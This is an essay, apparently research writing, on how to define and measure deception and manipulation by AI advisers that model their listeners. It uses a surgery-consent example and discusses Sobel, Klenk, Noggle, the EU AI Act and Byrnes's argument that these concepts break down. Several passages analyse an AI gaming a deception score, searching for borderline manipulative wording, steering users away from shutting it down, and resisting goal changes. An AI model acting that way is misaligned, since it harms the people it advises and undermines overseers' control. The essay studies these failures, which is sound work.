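| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5000 | 1.00 |
| After, if she infers a little | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3625 | 0.65 |
| After, if she infers a lot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6425 | 0.85 |

The sentence passes if she infers only a little and fails if she infers a lot, with the dividing line at a $c_2$ of about 0.71. It would always pass if only survival counted, and always fail if only complications did.

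The weights matter just as much. If survival counts double, her error in the last row falls from 0.75 to 0.645, so the sentence now passes. Someone could get the same result without changing the weights by adding "few patients die" to the list as though it were a separate belief.

The last row also passes on absolute error, which the 2025 score uses. Absolute and squared error give the same result when beliefs are all-or-nothing, but can give different results for credences. Absolute error has another drawback when the speaker is unsure. An adviser that is 60% confident of something would minimise the absolute error it expects the patient to have by making her certain of it. To minimise the squared error it expects, it would bring her to 60% confidence too.

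### When every sentence misleads somewhere

If nearly every statement makes some belief less accurate, a strict definition would count nearly every statement as deceptive. One way to avoid this is to judge the speaker's reporting policy over many cases. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the well-informed judge becomes less accurate about some innocent defendants, but her average squared error over all 1,000 defendants falls from 0.21 to 0.15. For the judge who wrongly thinks that the test never flags an innocent person, it rises to 0.30. The average therefore distinguishes the two judges, even though they hear the same reports. Tarsney's phrase "tends to" also fits judging over many cases.

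Another way is to compare a message with the others that the speaker could have sent. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message $m$ deceptive if some available message $n$ would have left the listener closer to the truth, in the sense that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho, \qquad p<1$$

where $\mu$ gives her beliefs after each message and $\rho$ is a set of beliefs that rules out the truth. The message $n$ must leave the truth at least possible in her eyes.

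Suppose the adviser could have said "90% survive, but complications are common", which would have left the patient at 0.95 and 0.2. If she infers only a little from "90% survive" alone, she is at 0.95 and 0.6. If we treat the two beliefs as independent, her new beliefs are a 50-50 mixture of those the fuller sentence would have given her and certainty that complications are rare. "90% survive" is therefore deceptive on Sobel's definition, even though it was not deceptive when we compared it with her starting beliefs.

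Sobel's definition doesn't need weights, because it doesn't rank two messages when one is better on one belief and worse on another. If the patient infers a lot from a message and the only alternative is to leave her beliefs unchanged, neither option is deceptive. Sobel also proves that a speaker with a finite set of messages can always avoid deception.

This makes the standard stricter for a speaker with more options. A doctor can think of a few ways to describe the operation, while an AI adviser can compare thousands and will often find one that leaves the patient slightly better informed. Taken literally, the definition would then count every description that informs the patient less well as deceptive. A usable version would have to ignore improvements that are tiny or that require the patient to read a lot.

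### Listeners who go wrong whatever they hear

Some patients are so suspicious that any answer makes their beliefs less accurate. Suppose most people survive, but a patient's credence in this drops from 0.5 to 0.4 whatever the adviser says. If deception is measured against her starting beliefs, every answer deceives her, including the truth. Sobel's definition avoids this result because no other message would have left her with more accurate beliefs. The Federal Trade Commission's test would also not count the adviser as deceptive, because the patient's reaction isn't reasonable.

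The two tests give different answers if the adviser knows a sentence that the listener would understand. A seller addressing the public can fairly say that it didn't foresee an odd reading, but an adviser with a detailed model of the listener did foresee it. Under Sobel's comparison, the adviser is responsible for not using the clearer sentence. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 score can overstate deception when a listener reads too much into small cues, and understate it when she resists changing her mind. They avoided the problem by assuming a rational listener.

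### Helpful falsehoods

The patient who thinks all doctors exaggerate, and so takes "90% survive" to mean 80%, is a harder case. If the adviser told her that everyone survives, she might conclude that 90% do, which is correct. A score based on the accuracy of her belief about survival would therefore favour the lie. Sobel's definition even counts the honest figure as deceptive, because it compares it with alternatives that include false statements.

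A score based on decisions has the same weakness. The action-oriented speaker in the simulation by Sumers and colleagues would count as altruistic under the 2024 measure with reward for decisions, although most of what it said was false.

One reply is to distinguish effects on beliefs from effects on decisions. On Tarsney's account, an exaggeration that leads someone to a choice she would endorse can deceive her about the facts without manipulating her choice. Sobel likewise allows that deception can benefit the person deceived. The distinction fits the ratings in the 2024 study, which followed beliefs more closely than decisions.

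Keeping them apart doesn't help with the suspicious patient, because her belief about survival does become more accurate. In her case, it is better to compare only true statements. The adviser could show her the hospital's records or explain that it hasn't rounded the figure up. Effects on the listener seem more useful for choosing among true statements than for justifying false ones.

### Computing the score and gaming it

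Tarsney thought it was unrealistic to test systems directly by his definition at scale. Evaluators would have to compare people's beliefs before and after reading a system's output with the beliefs they endorse after careful study, which would take thousands of hours for each model. He proposed training other AI systems to do much of this work. An adviser with a detailed model of the listener could go further by estimating how a sentence would affect this patient before saying it.

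Present models may not be accurate enough. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the best model's predictions were wrong by 14 points on average. If the adviser predicts that $c_2$ will be 0.6 and is wrong by that much, $c_2$ could be 0.74, and a sentence that seemed to pass would fail. Predicting what the patient would endorse after seeing all the evidence is harder still, and few people ever go through that process, so there would be little to check the predictions against.

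A system that can compute the score can also optimise it, and a low total can hide a serious false belief. Suppose the list contains four beliefs, each with a credence of 0.5, so the total squared error is 1.00. The adviser brings three trivial ones, about parking, visiting hours and food, to within 0.05 of the truth. It also raises the patient's credence in the false belief that complications are rare to 0.95. The total falls to 0.91, so the adviser passes.

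Scoring each belief separately would stop this, but it would bring back the problem that nearly every sentence makes something worse. It also wouldn't protect beliefs that nobody put on the list. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume it also has many bedrooms. They left such connections out of their tests because human raters would have struggled to judge them reliably. Their model therefore learned to protect a listener's beliefs about five separate features of a house, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would avoid misleading her about a sixth.

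## What separates persuasion from manipulation when both work by predictable causes?

An AI adviser could make all of a patient's beliefs more accurate and still get her consent in the wrong way. Suppose it reminds her that her daughter will worry if she refuses the operation, and repeats this whenever she hesitates, until she gives in. Her daughter really will worry, so the patient believes nothing false, but most people would say that the adviser manipulated her. They wouldn't say so if she had agreed after it explained the risks and benefits, even if it could predict her answer equally well in both cases.

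Philosophers have several competing accounts of how persuasion differs from manipulation. They developed most of these accounts to describe human manipulators, who can only guess how their targets will react. Some apply much better than others to a speaker that has a detailed model of the listener.

### Hidden influence

One popular answer is that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, even by trying. On this definition, lying to someone to get them to do something is one kind of manipulation, and playing on their feelings without their noticing is another.

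The definition works best for influences that lose much of their power once people see them. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, because the placement relies on a bias they don't notice, whereas nutrition labels encourage them to think. They also worry about companies using data to find weaknesses peculiar to one person. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target ads at them.

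Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because the target can often see what is happening. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit, so he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would reply that people who do this are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, so they have only attempted manipulation.

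Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the target's reaction rather than the manipulator's actions. On this view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she notices, and if she could have noticed but didn't, she seems partly to blame. Noticing also doesn't always protect the target. Klenk describes Zaire, a marketing expert who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

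### Interfering with reason

Another common definition, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too narrow. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked as well as people imagine, but Mike's case doesn't fit, since Janice thinks about her parents' fear and decides to stay at home. Widening the definition to include every influence that isn't a rational argument makes it far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which makes a good impression but is poor evidence of what someone is like on other days.

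More recent accounts hold that manipulators interfere with reasoning instead of bypassing it. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, the manipulator needs her to keep reasoning because he uses her reasoning for his own ends. This fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plants a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello and lets him draw his own conclusions.

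One objection in the encyclopedia is that these accounts don't specify which of the many kinds of reasons matter. In the case of Mike's guilt trip, for example, Janice's parents' fear gives her a moral reason to stay at home, but perhaps no reason of self-interest. Whether Mike interfered with her response to her reasons depends on which kind we count.

Robert Noggle gave a more specific account in 1996, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from these ideals. Barnhill accepts most of this, but adds that the change must typically be against the person's interests. Noggle's account fits Iago well, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. It also explains what is wrong with making someone feel guiltier than she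 should.

People disagree about how guilty someone should feel, so Noggle used the influencer's own ideals as the standard. This makes manipulation resemble lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. Awkwardly, it also implies that Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes this problem to an extreme by imagining Egon, who believes that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve his own interests. Egon lies and plays on people's feelings whenever it helps him, but on Noggle's 1996 account he never manipulates anyone, because he never moves anyone away from what he considers their ideal state.

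Egon is far-fetched as a person, but he resembles an AI system whose only standard is its own score. If the consent-seeking adviser has any ideal for the patient's state of mind, it is whatever state leads her to consent. An account of manipulation that covers this adviser needs a standard other than his own ideal. Tarsney's definition, for example, uses what the patient herself would endorse after careful thought.

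### Pressure

Some manipulation seems to involve no trick. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. He hasn't convinced her that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. They placed manipulation of this kind between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that the target can hardly refuse. Nagging and emotional blackmail fit this account well, but Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so pressure can be only one form of manipulation.

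Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure makes her act against her own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop a teenager's nagging. This seems right about the parent, but the patient who takes the drug may have correctly judged that a good relationship with her doctor is worth it. In that case she made no mistake, but the doctor still pressured her improperly.

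Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on finding a definition. He argues that we call influence manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine. The resemblance is stronger when the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, hides what he is doing, has effects she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in that situation. No single feature is necessary. His account explains the variety of Irving's tactics with Tonya better than any of the definitions.

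A drawback of Cohen's account is that manipulation has no clear boundary and isn't even typically bad. Cohen counts some innocent behaviour, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more smoothly. If an AI system had a detailed model of its listener, nearly everything it said would have at least some features of manipulation, so someone writing a rule against manipulation would have to decide how much was too much. Barnhill has suggested that in practical ethics we should often worry less about whether something counts as manipulation and ask whether the particular feature that bothers us is wrong.

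### Not caring about reasons

Klenk himself views manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they want you to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows you any reasons for it. The advertisers in Zaire's case want her to buy baby products and will show her whatever works, even if it gives her no reason to have a child. On Klenk's view, this is manipulative whether or not she notices.

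This account suits software particularly well because it doesn't require malice or a plan to mislead. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies a similar view to YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which picks videos that serve its goal without checking whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. The algorithm could easily settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers who think manipulation requires an intention to mislead must say that this algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, or does so only in a looser sense.

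People often influence each other harmlessly without caring about reasons. You might hug a grieving friend because it will make him feel better, without wondering whether the hug shows him a reason to. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral word, so he accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible. But in that sense of the word, calling an adviser manipulative doesn't tell us that it has done anything wrong.

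### What a listener model changes

The patient may know that the adviser wants her consent and picks words for their effect, but she can't discover that one phrase raises her chance of accepting from 56% to 82%. If an influence is covert whenever she can't see how it works, then everything the adviser says is covert, including a clear explanation chosen because she would understand it. Under a narrower definition, an influence is covert only when she doesn't know what the adviser is trying to do. The adviser could then avoid manipulating her by announcing its aim and using whatever wording it likes, though Zaire's case suggests that the announcement might not protect her.

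Susser and colleagues can exclude the clear explanation from manipulation because their definition also requires the speaker to exploit a weakness. But the listener model predicts how the patient will react without labeling any reaction a weakness. She is more likely to accept an operation when she hears the word "survive", and also when there is good evidence that it works. To call only her reaction to the wording a weakness, we need to know what counts as good reasoning, so the definition depends on the same question as accounts based on reasons.

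Those accounts work better when people's reactions are predictable. A mathematician will predictably accept a valid proof, but showing her one isn't manipulation, because the proof bears on whether the theorem is true. Similarly, the survival rate bears on whether a patient should have the operation. But an adviser that always uses the wording with the higher acceptance rate gets extra consent from a reaction that doesn't track the patient's reasons, even if she takes the wording as a sign that the adviser favors the operation. This is true however predictable she is, provided that it still makes sense to talk about reasons once we can explain all her reactions by their causes.

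### An adviser that gives only good reasons

Now suppose the adviser mentions only true facts that bear on the patient's decision, but picks the ones that make her most likely to consent. Her chance of consenting starts at 50%, and each fact she hears raises or lowers it by a fixed number of percentage points. The last column of the table shows how much each fact would change that chance if she gave the fact the weight she would endorse after careful thought. All the numbers are invented.

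| Fact | Predicted change | Change at the weight she would endorse |
|---|---|---|
| The operation usually relieves the pain | +10 | +10 |
| She could lift her granddaughter again | +25 | +5 |
| She would need three months off work | −15 | −15 |
| Physiotherapy works about as well for many patients | −20 | −20 |

The adviser tells her about the pain and her granddaughter, which brings her chance of consenting to 85%. If it told her all four facts, her chance would be 50%. If she also gave each fact the weight she would endorse, her chance would be 30%.

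Thirty-five of the 55 extra points come from selective emphasis, because the adviser left out the facts against the operation. The other 20 would remain even if the adviser told her everything, because they come from a good reason that moves her more than she would want it to.

The accounts disagree about this adviser. It probably isn't manipulative on Klenk's definition, because it limits itself to good reasons and so takes care that its words reveal reasons. An adviser that searched every possible sentence without that limit would be manipulative, even if it chose the same sentence about the granddaughter. Noggle's account can explain what is wrong in both cases, because he thought people could also go wrong by paying too much attention to something less relevant. But this explanation has to use the patient's standards of relevance, since an adviser like Egon would think she was paying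 the right amount of attention.

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. This adviser gives the patient only good reasons, but it chooses them by how much they will sway her. Trial lawyers choose their arguments in much the same way, and few people call that manipulation, but a judge also hears from the other side's lawyer. The patient hears only from the adviser, and she expects it to help her decide.

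Choosing reasons by their predicted effect can't be wrong in itself, because a good teacher also picks the example that a particular pupil will understand. But the teacher would drop the example if it made the pupil confident of a wrong answer. We could check the adviser for the same difference by asking what it would have told this patient if the hospital had wanted her to refuse. If it would have talked about physiotherapy and time off work and left out her granddaughter, it was choosing reasons to get the decision the hospital wanted. An adviser trying to help her decide would give her the same facts in either case. This seems a better test than whether each reason is good, though it requires knowing what the adviser would have said with a different goal.

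### Measuring manipulation in an AI system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for features of manipulation that researchers could measure in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. It finds that existing definitions draw on four: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive with a causal diagram like the one for Bob and his garage, by checking whether a path runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. An adviser that earns reward for consent has such a path through the patient's feelings. But it is often unclear how to draw the diagram, and a system may never learn to act on the incentive. A system without the incentive may still copy manipulative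 writing from its training data. How far ahead the system plans also matters, because a recommender can't get someone addicted with one video but might with hundreds.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require a humanlike mind. They include intent in their definition of manipulation to exclude accidents, such as when a system trying random actions during training happens to manipulate someone once. One test for intent is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Many proposed tests require knowing what the system is trying to achieve and what it expects to happen, which is hard to find out for a language model.

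Covertness is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people whether they are aware of this, but they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, for example by having them predict what it will do. The patient would probably do badly on this test with any adviser that had a detailed model of her, whether or not it was helping her.

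Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Janice's case is a problem for this argument. She could see what her father was doing, and it would be strange to call it ordinary persuasion, but it doesn't seem to be coercion either, because he left her free to go to New York.

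To measure harm, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They could consider how the patient would have fared with no adviser, with a human doctor or with the same adviser using different words, and each comparison might give a different answer. Comparing her with how she was before the conversation doesn't work, because learning something useful changes people too. They must also judge which changes are bad. Some researchers have tried to avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would include a system that chooses maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it didn't influence them.

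One system that Hackenburg and colleagues built sends the reply predicted to change the listener's belief most. Its design gives it two of the four features, incentive and intent. On a definition that uses all four, whether it manipulates anyone would also depend on what its listeners understood about it and whether it left them worse off.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the version of the ban that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. That version covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they meet two conditions. The system must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause someone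 to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act passed in 2024 with a similar ban.

Parliament's wording would be hard to apply to the adviser. About 26 more patients in a hundred accept the operation when the adviser says "90% survive" instead of "10% die". Two or three of those 26 would die in the operation, but the others might live longer or in less pain than if they had refused. It would therefore be unclear whether the adviser had caused significant harm, even if it had steered patients deliberately and measurably.

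It is also unclear how much intention matters. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, but the ban also covers a system that merely has the effect of distorting behaviour. Franklin and colleagues recommend defining manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, but concede that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. They also want the ban to cover changes to people's preferences, because a system could change what someone wants long before that change affects her behaviour.

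Some of their other proposals work poorly for an adviser with a detailed model of its listener. They favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which includes influencing someone who is likely to be unaware of how the influence works. The adviser would meet this definition almost every time it spoke. Separating manipulation from honest advice would then depend almost entirely on their next check, whether the technique significantly reduces the listener's ability to act on her own values. They also say that a decision is informed only if it is free from manipulation. All manipulation would then impair informed decisions by definition, so the ban's condition about informed decisions would no longer help to identify manipulation.

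Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent the harm that long relationships with chatbots can cause. A chatbot could worsen someone's mental health over months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it relies too much on transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system. People can form a close emotional bond with a chatbot even when they know it is an AI, and Krook reports growing evidence that telling them so can make them trust it more.

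## Does a better model of people make these concepts fall apart?

Most accounts of manipulation assume that people have reasons, wants and choices of their own. An AI system that predicted people in enough detail might stop describing them that way. Its model might represent a patient as a chain of causes that starts with a sentence from the system and ends with her decision. It isn't obvious what a rule against manipulating her would refer to in that model.

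### Coins and ghosts

A system's ontology is the set of basic things and properties that its model of the world contains. An ontological shift is a change in that set. "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, describes the problem this can cause. Programmers may define an agent's goal in terms of the objects in its model. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and the agent can't plan for it until there is a way to translate it into the new model's terms.

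Wei Dai's 2012 essay "Ontological Crisis in Humans" describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and furniture. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, which has no such objects, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer applies to anything. Dai asked what people should do when their own values depend on concepts that turn out to be confused, and left the question open.

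A programmer could repair that robot by working out which clumps of particles are coins and restating the goal in those terms. But if the goal had been to please the ghost in the attic, there would be nothing to translate, because no clump of particles is the ghost. A rule against manipulation might be translatable, like the coin goal, or it might refer to nothing, like the ghost goal.

### Byrnes's argument

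Steven Byrnes suspects that manipulation is more like the ghost. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) starts from how people ordinarily think about each other. We find other people hard to predict, and we treat this as a property of the person instead of a gap in our knowledge. If we can't predict someone's exact movements but can predict that they will end with a sip of coffee, we say they want coffee. We then imagine a self that does this wanting, and we imagine that nothing causes its wants.

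Learning about a cause makes a choice seem less like one's own. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which makes people want food, and Byrnes says he might see himself as partly its puppet after learning this. The feeling that something acts on its own doesn't track real unpredictability very well. To him, the clicks of a Geiger counter seem mechanical although physics can't predict them, while Homer Simpson seems alive even in a rerun.

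On this view, we decide who is responsible for an action by tracing its causes back until we reach somebody's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that he used you. If he had told you the truth, we would have traced it back only as far as your own will. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

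But nobody has an uncaused will. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* describes the best-known challenge to free will. If the state of the early universe settled everything that came later, someone who chose coffee this morning could not have chosen tea. Randomness in the brain wouldn't help, because a random event isn't a self that wants something. So if we keep tracing causes, we never reach a natural place to stop. Your decision to press the button came partly from Bob, but also from your upbringing and your breakfast, and Bob's decision to lie had its own causes.

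Byrnes expects very capable AI systems to end up with accurate beliefs, concepts that closely match how the world works, and goals attached to those concepts. In his view, as a system's model of a person improves, it makes less sense to ask whether that person is acting freely or being manipulated, because even their deepest wishes come from their biology and circumstances. He compares such a system's view of people to a person's view of a pile of rocks they are balancing. The person can avoid thinking about where the rocks will end up, but can't let the rocks decide.

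He then raises an objection to his own argument. People also have this confused picture of the will and still manage to help each other, so perhaps the confusion is harmless. By analogy, the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, so his intuitive picture of the world puts it at the wrong distance, but he could still plan routes to it for NASA.

But Byrnes draws a pessimistic lesson from this. If he worked at NASA, he would plan with physics and diagrams and ignore his intuitive idea of the moon. Likewise, as a system got better at modelling people, it would rely more on its accurate model and less on the intuitive model. The concept of manipulation belongs to the intuitive model, so it would have little effect on the system's plans.

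People who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill and think of it as inspiration or leadership. Dale Carnegie's book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and few would have bought it as "How to Manipulate People". An AI system might do the same. Byrnes thinks that a system that wants to make paperclips, but also wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating anyone, might gradually shift the norms towards paperclips and regard each step as helpful advice.

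Byrnes limits his argument to a hypothetical AI whose motivations work somewhat like those of a human brain, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models. He is also looking for a kind of definition that many useful concepts lack. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, calls it a "True Name", roughly a definition that would stay correct even when a powerful system was searching for loopholes in it.

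Byrnes's account of how people think about free will has some support. In *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, May (2014) argued, partly from experiments with non-specialists, that the ordinary idea contains a tension. Determinism seems to take away our options, but without it our choices seem to be a matter of luck. This supports Byrnes's view that the ordinary idea is confused, but suggests a different confusion. If people don't want their choices to be luck, they want them to have the right kind of causes, such as their own thinking. We could build a concept of manipulation on that part of the idea by asking which causes produced a choice instead of whether it had any.

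### Rebuilding the concepts without free will

One commenter on Byrnes's essay described deception without mentioning free will. In the commenter's example, a human and an AI system each have preferences. The AI says something false or partly true that predictably gives the human a false belief, and the human acts on that belief in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes replied that any one example can leave out free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will still affects what people mean by words like "deception". He thought this example depended mostly on the ideas that the AI was aiming at what the human would end up wanting and that anyone who sympathised with the human would disapprove.

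The commenter's argument seems stronger. The description needs only a statement, a predicted belief, a fact that contradicts the belief, and each party's ranking of the outcomes. A system could use all of these no matter how well it understood the human. The same is true of the formal definitions by Sobel and by Ward and colleagues, which don't mention an uncaused will either. The problems with those definitions, such as counting a known risk as a false belief, don't come from free will.

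When the commenter pressed the point, Byrnes said he had discussed free will mainly to open readers to the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. Nobody doubts that socks exist and could in principle be defined precisely, but he wanted readers to be less confident of this about manipulation. That is a much weaker claim than saying the concept must fall apart.

Another commenter defended the idea of wanting by appealing to control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots. In control theory, a system controls for something if it acts to push an error towards zero. A thermostat that controls for 20 degrees still does so after you learn how its wiring works. Byrnes accepted that well-defined ideas like this can exist alongside confused ones, but saw no point in arguing about which of them an ordinary word like "wanting" really means. He mentioned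 that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended free will in a 1984 book, then wondered in a 2015 preface whether he should have dropped the term.

An AI developer doesn't need to settle what the ordinary word means, because they can write the rule using a well-defined idea instead. But that idea has to cover the cases people care about, and Byrnes gives a good example of a definition that doesn't. If an AI brainwashed you into wanting paperclips, and you then pursued them with great ingenuity, you would still be an agent on any definition based only on how cleverly you pursued your goals. Such a definition would miss the harm the AI did when it replaced your original goals.

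A different commenter proposed a way to tell manipulation from counsel, which deals with part of this problem. If an AI manipulates people into wanting pink ponies, you can predict that outcome without knowing anything about them. To predict what they will want after it counsels them, you need to know who they are, because different people will reach different conclusions.

Suppose 100 patients talk to an adviser. Half of them would want the operation if they understood everything relevant, and the other half wouldn't. These are invented figures for how many accept:

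| | Of the 50 who would want it | Of the 50 who wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser that explains the choice | 45 | 8 |
| Adviser that seeks consent | 48 | 46 |

With the first adviser, the outcome depends heavily on the patient, while nearly everyone accepts with the second. The difference between the two rows would remain even if both advisers could predict every patient perfectly, so at least one useful distinction doesn't depend on people being unpredictable. A better listener model would also make the difference easier to measure, because the adviser could estimate both rows without talking to anyone.

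But the commenter noticed that it gives no sharp line. An AI could let you lean towards pink ponies or magenta mermaids, then manipulate you the rest of the way. The outcome would depend on you a little, though much less than with real counsel. The table also sorts patients by what they would want if well informed, which assumes that there is an answer to what they would want.

### Clear cases and a vague edge

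Some commenters thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision. One complained about treating the whole subject as an unsolvable mess when some cases are clear. For instance, the commenter said, if you agree to let someone change you, it is therapy or coaching and not manipulation. Another commenter replied that many people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

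That reply shows that consent is an unreliable sign, but some cases are still clear. An adviser that invents a survival rate to get a patient's consent has wronged her, and one that gives her the real rate when she asks for it hasn't. Many concepts have vague boundaries and are still useful, because most of what we do isn't borderline.

A system that searches for the most effective sentence may use borderline ones much more often than a human speaker would. Suppose the adviser compares 10,000 sentences, of which a rule against manipulation clearly forbids the 500 most effective and another 100 are borderline. If the adviser is still trying to get consent, and the borderline sentences work better than the innocent ones, it will use a borderline sentence every time. A human speaker with the same goal would consider only a handful of sentences, probably none of them borderline.

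Two commenters disagreed about a case like this. One thought that people could judge well enough what counts as manipulation, especially if the AI told them about its borderline tactics and let them object. The other imagined an AI that did whatever would lead to the most pink ponies, as long as its user wouldn't consider it manipulation. An outside observer would probably see this as severe manipulation, even though the user never objected. The first commenter answered that if an honest AI talks you into a future, you must like that future. The second replied that the AI could steer you away from asking questions that would lead you to shut it down.

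The second commenter's worry seems right if the AI still wants ponies and only a rule restrains it. The commenter who trusted human judgement was imagining an AI that really wanted to avoid manipulating people, and such an AI would have no reason to look for borderline cases. The danger comes from combining a vague rule with a strong search for ways around it. A rule against "unreasonable" or "excessive" influence would carry the same danger, so the problem doesn't depend on confusion in our ideas about the will.

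The commenter habryka found the essay clarifying for a related reason. Habryka had long doubted that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would be enough for vastly superintelligent systems, and expected people would first have to give such systems the right values.

### Wentworth's argument from the parts of a mind

Wentworth himself gave a reason to think non-manipulation does have a precise definition. A general problem-solver breaks a problem into smaller ones and assigns them to different parts of itself. One part could often reach its own goal more easily by taking over another. If this kept happening, the system could never solve anything complicated. So any capable mind must already have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and perhaps most minds arrive at the same one. Wentworth admitted he couldn't say what that method was.

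Byrnes answered with the example of someone who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater and wants to look nice in it. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but would shrink it. The person doesn't solve this by giving up the wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no separate part that cares only about drying. We attend to one piece of a plan at a time, as we look at one patch of a large painting, while the rest stays in the background.

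Wentworth pointed out that people sometimes get so absorbed in one step that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they usually notice afterwards and learn from it. Another commenter observed that someone who needs to buy food might tie a string around a finger as a reminder, but wouldn't make themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. People often manage their own future behaviour, but most never consider methods like the second one.

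Even if Wentworth is right, his argument may not help the patient. The parts of a mind succeed or fail together, so evolution or training will tend to remove a part that hijacks the others. Nothing similar happens to an adviser that hijacks a patient, unless someone notices and penalises it. An AI could therefore have an excellent way of keeping its own parts from hijacking each other and never apply it to people.

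The parts of a mind also have fixed tasks, so whether another part has changed them is a plain fact. Byrnes made a similar point about an AI that wants paperclips, which would resist having its goal changed simply because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. But people are often still working out what they want. If a patient hasn't decided how to weigh years without pain against a one in ten chance of dying, the patient has no fixed goal for an adviser to change.

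### Is deception better anchored than manipulation?

If a patient believes her surgeon has done an operation many times and the surgeon has done it twice, she is wrong, and nothing an adviser says to her can change that. But the adviser can change what she wants, so if we judge whether it manipulated her by asking whether she got what she wanted, its own words may have helped to produce the answer. Byrnes notes that we can't rely on her opinion afterwards either, since someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it.

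This suggests a rule against deception should survive an ontological shift better than a rule against manipulation. A system that understands the world better will usually be better at telling which beliefs are false. It may not represent the patient as having beliefs in the ordinary sense, but if it can predict her behaviour, it can work out that she acts as though the surgeon were well practised. Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour, so acting this way counts as believing it under their definition.

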